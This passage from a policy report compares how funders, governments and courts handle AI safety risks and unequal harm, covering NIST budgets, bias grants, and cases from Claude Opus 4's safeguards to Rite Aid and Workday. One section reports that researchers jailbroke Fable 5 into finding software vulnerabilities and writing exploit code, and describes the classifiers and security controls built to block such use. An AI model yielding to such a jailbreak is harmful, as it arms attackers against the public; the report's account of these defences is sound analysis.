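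NIST could remove the phrase "diversity, equity and inclusion" and still keep its advice on measuring error rates by group. If it removes that advice too, an organisation that follows the framework could assess its AI system without learning that the system works worse for some people, unless another rule requires the comparison.

### What public budgets reveal

Before it was renamed, the British institute had its own grant programme, with UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, as a partner. The UK government announced the programme at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, in *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*. Its subject, adapting infrastructure and systems to a world with AI "embedded in everything we do", was broad enough to include a project on unequal effects, but the announcement does not show which projects won money.

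Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill* reports that the U.S. Congress gave NIST instructions about AI spending for fiscal 2026. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026), a set of slides from June, includes plans for fiscal 2027.

| Amount | Period | What it covers | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| £8.5 million | Announced in 2024 | Research grants from the British institute | Announced total |
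| At least $55 million | US fiscal 2026 | NIST's AI research and measurement science | Minimum set by Congress |
| Up to $10 million | US fiscal 2026 | Expanding NIST's AI work through CAISI | Maximum set by Congress |
| $17.0 million more | US fiscal 2027 | NIST's AI work, including more work at CAISI | Budget request |

These four amounts don't add up to a meaningful total, because the $10 million may be part of the $55 million and the $17 million is a requested increase rather than a budget. None of them is an amount for work on bias or on catastrophic risks.

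The American figures show that the Commerce Department's change of name was not a retreat from testing AI. For 2027, NIST requested more money for AI but $729.2 million for its laboratory programmes as a whole, 14% less than the $843.9 million it received for 2026. The House's version of the budget gave those programmes $725.4 million. If Congress agrees to the increase for AI, other laboratory work will have to shrink.

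Headline totals can mislead readers about whether funding rose or fell. Federal Budget IQ reports that NIST's research account grew by $392 million in 2026, to about $1.2 billion. According to NIST's slides, spending on its laboratories fell that year, from $857.2 million to $843.9 million. The account grew because it also included $405.3 million for projects chosen by Congress, many of them outside the agency. Someone who saw only the total could wrongly conclude that NIST had far more money for measuring AI.

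### Grants on bias and health equity

Institute budgets cover only part of the research on unequal harm. Universities and hospitals do much of it with grants from other agencies, and those grants became less secure in 2025. Undark reported early that year that some researchers who study oximeters and skin tone feared for their funding because of President Trump's campaign against DEI programmes. Their fears are evidence of a threat to funding but don't show that any grant was cancelled. NIST's budget documents don't record how many grants on bias other agencies ended or restored, or how many of those grants concerned AI.

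The total lost to ended grants also depends on whether a list records whole awards or only unpaid money. Suppose an agency awards $3 million over five years and ends the grant after paying $1.8 million. The loss would be $3 million by the first measure and $1.2 million by the second. If a court later ordered the agency to resume payments, the grant could appear in lists of both terminations and restorations. The study might still not recover, because the researchers could have lost staff or patients during the gap.

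Deciding which grants concern AI is no easier. Researchers studying why a hospital's scheduling software gives poor patients worse appointments might describe their work as health services research. Oximeter studies do not usually concern AI, but they bear directly on whether regulators treat unequal performance as a safety problem. Counting only grants with "AI" in the title would miss both.

### Private money and influence

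Silva and Oduro argue that AI safety gained its influence partly through money. They also propose that company policies could affect research budgets, because frontier safety frameworks determine which evaluations get built, and those evaluations influence which research funders will pay for and journals will publish. A young researcher with a good test for bioweapons skills would then get a grant more easily than one with a good test for unequal medical advice.

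The argument is plausible, especially for contractors that develop tests for AI companies. But Silva and Oduro studied conference papers rather than grants, so their results can't show where the money came from. The influence could also run the other way if donors who worried about extinction supported the people who later wrote the frameworks.

Researchers could test the argument using grant records if the records included the original calls for proposals. A call limited to "catastrophic risks from advanced AI" would exclude most work on hiring bias, whatever its quality. A call for "trustworthy AI" would leave the choice to reviewers, so an applicant's chances would depend more on who the reviewers were. Comparing funded and rejected applications would show how much the wording mattered, but funders seldom publish the rejected ones.

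Totals from private funders need the same care as government budgets. A foundation that concentrates on catastrophic risk may report grants it has already paid, while a coalition concerned with rights and present harms, such as Humanity AI, may announce what its members intend to spend over several years. The ratio of those totals would not show how much more funding one kind of research receives. Some grants also belong to both kinds. A project that tests whether a safety filter blocks harmless messages in African American English concerns both a safety tool and discrimination, so each funder could count it as its own.

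Company spending is even harder to trace. An AI developer's grant programme may publish its recipients, but the salaries of employees who test unreleased models are part of much larger research budgets. A company could spend nothing on outside grants for fairness and have 50 people working on it, or fund a few professors while cutting its own team. The interviews in Reuel's audit suggest that the time staff spend addressing bias depends on what helps sell the product, which a list of grants would not show.

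### Changing labels and competing explanations

Researchers can retitle a project without changing it. If "racial bias in chest X-ray models" became a risky title for an application, a team could propose "performance of chest X-ray models across hospitals" and use much of the same data. Someone searching for "bias" would record a decline even if the work continued. The search would also find NIST's "Bias Effects" group, whose stated subjects do not include discrimination.

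A new federal order makes such searches less reliable. On 29 September 2026, President Trump told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order applies to websites, reports and other documents that are not laws, and that agencies have followed it unevenly. The Energy Department announced research awards for "Super Intelligence", but half of the 12 Office of Science projects on its list still used "AI". California's governor has told state agencies to keep the old term.

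The order defines the new term using the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, so the new term covers the same technology. Suppose an agency funds 40 AI projects in each of two years, and 15 of the second year's projects use only the term "Super Intelligence". A search for "AI" and "artificial intelligence" would find 25 projects in the second year and show a fall of nearly 38%, although the number of projects had not changed.

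Even a complete count of lost grants would not show why agencies cut them. The British and American institutes moved towards security within four months of each other, but their governments gave different reasons. Kyle presented the British change as a clearer division of work, and his department kept at least one programme on discrimination. The American change came alongside a federal order against ideological bias in AI and instructions to remove DEI from official guidance. The White House also listed climate change for removal from the risk framework, though that topic has little to do with the line between AI safety and fairness.

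Oximeter research offers one way to distinguish between two explanations for the cuts. If a narrower definition of AI safety caused them, grants for research on bias in AI would be cut while grants for research on bias in ordinary medical devices continued. If a general campaign against diversity programmes caused them, both kinds of grant would be cut. The oximeter researchers' fears fit the second explanation, because no definition of AI safety had ever determined whether they could get a grant.

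## What has been blocked, restricted or withdrawn

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which now focuses mainly on national security, has no formal power to block a model, but OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the general public in July 2026 only after CAISI had tested it. Since May 2025, companies and the US government have restricted at least three frontier releases because of what people might do with the models. Regulators and courts have also acted over unequal harm, but mostly against simpler technology and after it had been in use for years.

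### Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter protections than any of its earlier models. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes them. The company's policy at the time required these protections for any model that reached a threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or that Anthropic had not yet shown to be well below such a threshold. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the protections, but it applied them as a precaution and said it might remove them if further tests showed that the model fell short of the threshold.

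Anthropic released Opus 4 but restricted some of its answers. Smaller AI systems called classifiers monitor conversations and block information that could guide someone through the many steps of making a weapon. They are not meant to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin. Anthropic accepted that the classifiers would occasionally block legitimate requests. It also introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, which would slow a thief because the weights are so large.

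Anthropic applied classifiers to Opus 4 without having to show that the model had hurt anyone, or even that it could. A regulator could take a similar precaution with subgroup performance. If a small study left it unclear whether a diagnostic tool met the minimum standard for the smaller group, the regulator could limit the tool to the larger group until the manufacturer had better evidence. The FDA's draft criteria for oximeters already put the burden of proof on the manufacturer. But the precaution would do more harm in the diagnostic example, because patients in the smaller group would lose the test altogether, whereas Anthropic's classifiers inconvenience some users.

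### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company shut off both models for everyone because it could not reliably check its users' nationality.

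The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, described this as a grave flaw that Anthropic had refused to fix. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the claim is specific enough for others to check.

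Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the letter, according to War on the Rocks, a national security website. The government has not officially published it, so the legal basis is uncertain. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the Commerce Department most likely used the Export Administration Regulations. Under these rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

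The export rules probably do not reach this far. People who use a model online never receive its weights, and export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests its supporters thought the existing rules fell short. The department could argue that access amounts to export because a user can train a copy of a model on its answers to a huge number of questions. According to an essay published by the Harvard Law Review, comparable provisions in the export rules count against this argument.

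Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, as reported in Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day, after 19 days without it.

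This was the most forceful action against a frontier model in the period, and the government took it without using any published definition of AI safety. It did not have to show that more than 50 people might die, as the state frontier laws would require, or that the model had crossed a threshold in Anthropic's policy. Politics may also have played a part. The Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar capabilities, which the danger alone would not explain.

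Anthropic has since proposed a scale for judging jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The four criteria are how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily people can find it. None of them concerns who would be harmed, so a jailbreak that exposed only one ethnic group to attack would score no higher for that reason.

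### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June 2026. At the government's request, it instead gave access only to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were (OpenAI, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). OpenAI said that such a process should not become the long-term default. The government was concerned about cybersecurity, according to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026).

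OpenAI had concluded that its flagship model, Sol, did not reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in the company's framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete, working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore seems to have limited the release more because of the government's request than because of the framework, although it also cited uncertainty about how people might combine the model with other tools.

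CAISI carried out further tests while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) relies on an unnamed source who said the administration had given a "green light" for the broad launch. A White House official denied this, saying that companies need no permission and decide for themselves when to release. The official pointed to an executive order of 2 June that rules out mandatory licensing. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), the public release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the limited one.

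Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a political think tank, argues that the process was voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. This is plausible because the request came two weeks after the export order, but OpenAI has not said that it feared a similar order. Conner's October follow-up, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), says that the administration had still not published its framework for testing frontier models and that it was unclear which models the framework covered. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the framework includes any comparison between groups of users, though CAISI's focus on national security makes such a comparison unlikely.

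### Frontier releases and unequal harm

There is no well-documented case of a company or government delaying a frontier model because it harmed one group more than others. The closest public example is from February 2024, when Google suspended its Gemini chatbot's ability to generate images of people after users complained that it depicted historical figures with the wrong race. This differs from delaying a model over unequal harm because Google removed one feature from a product already in use, and many critics thought the company had overcorrected for bias, which is a different complaint from unequal performance.

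The lack of cases is consistent with the frameworks, most of which do not treat discrimination as a trigger for action. Developers may still act on bias without leaving a public record. A company that discovers during training that its model marks down women's job applications can change the training data and release the model on schedule. It has little reason to announce the problem, because rejected applicants might use the announcement in court. Companies have more reason to announce stronger safeguards against weapons, which make them look careful.

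### Rite Aid's facial recognition

The clearest ban linked to unequal harm came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law. In December 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid had used the technology in hundreds of stores to look for people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, which led employees to follow customers, search them, order them to leave or call the police. The FTC said employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after one false match.

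The FTC (2023) alleged in its complaint that Rite Aid never checked whether the system's accuracy varied by race or sex. The agency gave no error rates by group and relied instead on the confidence score attached to each match. Matches with low scores were more likely to be false, and scores were lower in stores where Black or Asian residents were the largest group in the area, and for photographs filed under typically female names. This evidence is indirect, and worse cameras or lighting in some stores might explain part of the pattern. It is harder to explain this way an incident in which the system matched a Black woman to a photograph that employees described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair". The employees called the police before they noticed the mistake.

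Rite Aid could not have worked out from its records how often the system was wrong, because employees recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of the alerts from December 2019 to July 2020. One photograph from a store in the Bronx, New York, set off more than 1,000 alerts in about two months, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of those alerts, and it was "Bad Match" every time.

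Under the FTC's test, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Like the FDA, the FTC weighs benefits against harm, but it counts more kinds of harm. Its complaint cited humiliation, damage to reputation, risk of wrongful arrest and loss of access to medicines. The FTC also did not need a limit on the gap between groups to bring its complaint. The charge included the failure to measure that gap, whereas under many AI rules a company that never measures a gap has nothing to report.

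The settlement required Rite Aid to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and to stop using any similar biometric system whose risks it could not control. Rite Aid disagreed with the allegations, according to WHYY's *Rite Aid banned from facial recognition tech use for 5 years*. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, the company said it had piloted the system in a limited number of stores and stopped more than three years earlier, before the FTC's investigation began. The ban therefore prevented the system's return rather than ending its use. Because the case settled, no court tested the evidence about race and sex.

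Besides unequal harm, the FTC objected to blurry photographs, poor training and a lack of monitoring, all of which endangered every customer. The agency might have sought the same ban even if the errors had affected all groups equally.

### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley sued it in 2023, alleging that its AI recommendation system discriminated by race, age and disability. Four other people over 40 later joined him, and say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and were rejected almost every time. The plaintiffs are suing under employment law that is much older than the software. Workday did not employ any of them, but in 2024 the court accepted that a vendor could be liable as the agent of employers that delegate screening to it.

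In May 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the age claims in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025) to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants can choose to join. The decision depended on whether the applicants were in a similar enough position. They had applied for different jobs at different companies, but the court found that Mobley had sufficiently alleged a unified policy, the use of Workday's system to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

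The court was willing to examine thousands of rejections together because they involved the same software, whereas the state frontier laws have a "single incident" condition. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, warns that courts may group rejections this way even when employers use a tool differently.

The court has not found that the software discriminates. The bar for preliminary certification is low (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), and defendants usually ask the court to break up the group after discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. Discovery may matter more to the applicants than certification, because it could give them data that no individual applicant could collect on how the system treated thousands of older and younger people. Colorado's repealed act would have required a similar analysis before anyone sued.

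The group could include millions of people. The court authorised notices to applicants aged 40 and over, who had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers, Wiggins Childs (2026). By then Workday had asked the court to dismiss the claims. The parties disagreed over whether federal age law allows applicants to sue over disparate impact. The charitable arm of AARP, an organisation for older Americans, argued that it does, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* (2026).

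The court's June 2026 ruling on Workday's motion was not a final ruling on the merits, according to the law firm Duane Morris. More than three years after Mobley sued, the court had not decided whether the software treats applicants unlawfully. Neither the 2025 certification nor a ruling on a motion to dismiss restricts the software's sale.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces laws against discrimination at work, backed Mobley earlier in the case. The law firm Fisher Phillips now expects federal agencies to bring few or no new cases based on disparate impact, and state agencies and private plaintiffs to bring more.

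### Europe's banned practices

There is no well-documented fine or withdrawal order under the EU's bans, the first of which took effect in February 2025. This is weak evidence about whether the bans work. Many countries were slow to set up enforcement authorities, and a company that quietly dropped a prohibited product to avoid a fine would have complied without creating a case.

### Refusals, recalls and warnings for medical devices

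Refusals of medical devices are hard to see because the FDA publishes a summary when it clears a device but generally keeps a refused application confidential. A manufacturer can also withdraw its application after reviewers ask for data it does not have, or agree to have the device cleared for a narrower use. If reviewers discovered that a diagnostic tool missed 28% of disease in one group, the public might see only a label that limits the tool to other patients. Researchers therefore cannot use public summaries to count how often the agency has acted on a performance gap between groups.

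Recalls are public, but they are poorly suited to devices that are less accurate for some groups. They usually concern devices that are defective or break the rules. An oximeter that reads two points too high on dark skin can still meet the pooled accuracy limit under which the FDA cleared it, so it may be working as its manufacturer promised. In February 2021, two months after the hospital comparison by Sjoding and colleagues, the FDA warned the public that skin pigmentation can affect oximeter readings, but it did not order existing models off the market.

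Plaintiffs have gone to court to seek measures the FDA did not require. In 2023 Roots Community Health Center, a clinic in Oakland, California, sued several companies that make or sell oximeters to stop them from selling the devices in the state without a warning about their accuracy on darker skin. A settlement can lead to a warning or a payment, but it binds only the companies that sign it and sets no accuracy standard for future devices.

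An individual patient has a harder task, because they would have to prove that an oximeter read too high on a particular day and that doctors would otherwise have acted differently. If the hospital took no arterial blood sample at the time, there would be no true value to compare with the reading. Studies of thousands of patients can establish the gap without showing which patients it harmed.

A device's route to market also affects whether injured patients can sue. The US Supreme Court decided in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that 510(k) clearance generally does not protect a manufacturer from claims under state law, partly because the FDA has only compared the device with an older one and has not independently established its safety. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that full premarket approval blocks many such claims. A patient harmed by an unequal error in a high-risk device with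 premarket approval may therefore have less chance in court than one harmed by a 510(k)-cleared oximeter.

In 2015 the manufacturer Smith & Nephew told surgeons to stop using one of its hip implants, the Birmingham Hip Resurfacing system, in women because they had needed repeat surgery more often than men. It also withdrew the smallest sizes. Women tend to need smaller implants, so size may explain part of the difference. The company continued to sell larger sizes for men. Women lost little access to treatment, because surgeons could give them a conventional hip replacement.

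This was easier than it would be for an oximeter because national joint registries record each patient's sex and any repeat operation, so the gap between men and women was visible without a special study. Repeat surgery is also unmistakable, whereas low oxygen can go unnoticed. Few registries record skin tone, and most AI tools have no comparable register of results.

### The cases compared

| Case | Harm | Legal basis | Timing | Outcome |
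|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Help with weapons of mass destruction | Company policy | At launch | On sale with stronger safeguards |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (2026) | Cyberattacks | Probably export controls | Three days after launch | Fable 5 unavailable until 1 July; some access to Mythos 5 from 26 June |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | Cyberattacks | Government request | Before public release | Selected partners only for 13 days |
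| Rite Aid (2023) | False accusations, especially of women and of Black, Asian and Latino shoppers | Consumer protection law | More than three years after use ended | Five-year ban |
| Mobley v. Workday (since 2023) | Alleged discrimination by age, race and disability | Employment discrimination law | After employers had rejected the applicants | No final ruling on the merits by June 2026 |
| Pulse oximeters (since 2021) | Missed low oxygen in people with dark skin | Device law and private lawsuits | After decades of use | FDA warning and draft limits |
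| Birmingham hip implant (2015) | Repeat surgery, more often in women | Manufacturer's decision under device law | After years of use | No longer for women; smallest sizes withdrawn |

Institutions restricted frontier models before anyone had shown an injury, but they acted on unequal harm after people had been hurt or said they had. The institutions also had different powers. The Commerce Department could send a letter that took effect the same day, whereas the FTC had to investigate and file a complaint in court. A national security agency with jurisdiction over hiring software might have acted on discrimination just as fast. Seven cases are too few to tell how much of the difference in timing came from the type of harm and how much from the legal powers.

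These cases also became public because a company announced them, a regulator filed papers or someone sued. Suppose companies discover serious gaps between groups in 40 products. They abandon 15, fix 20 before launch and release the other five, one of which leads to a lawsuit. The public record would then contain one late intervention and no early ones, although the companies had dealt with 35 of the 40 problems before release. The record could also overstate how often problems are dealt with, if most companies never look for gaps and most victims never learn why a product failed them.

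Abandoned products occasionally become public. Amazon developed a tool for ranking job applicants, found that it scored women's résumés lower, and eventually dropped it. The public learned of this in 2018 because former insiders talked to reporters, not because any rule required Amazon to disclose it.
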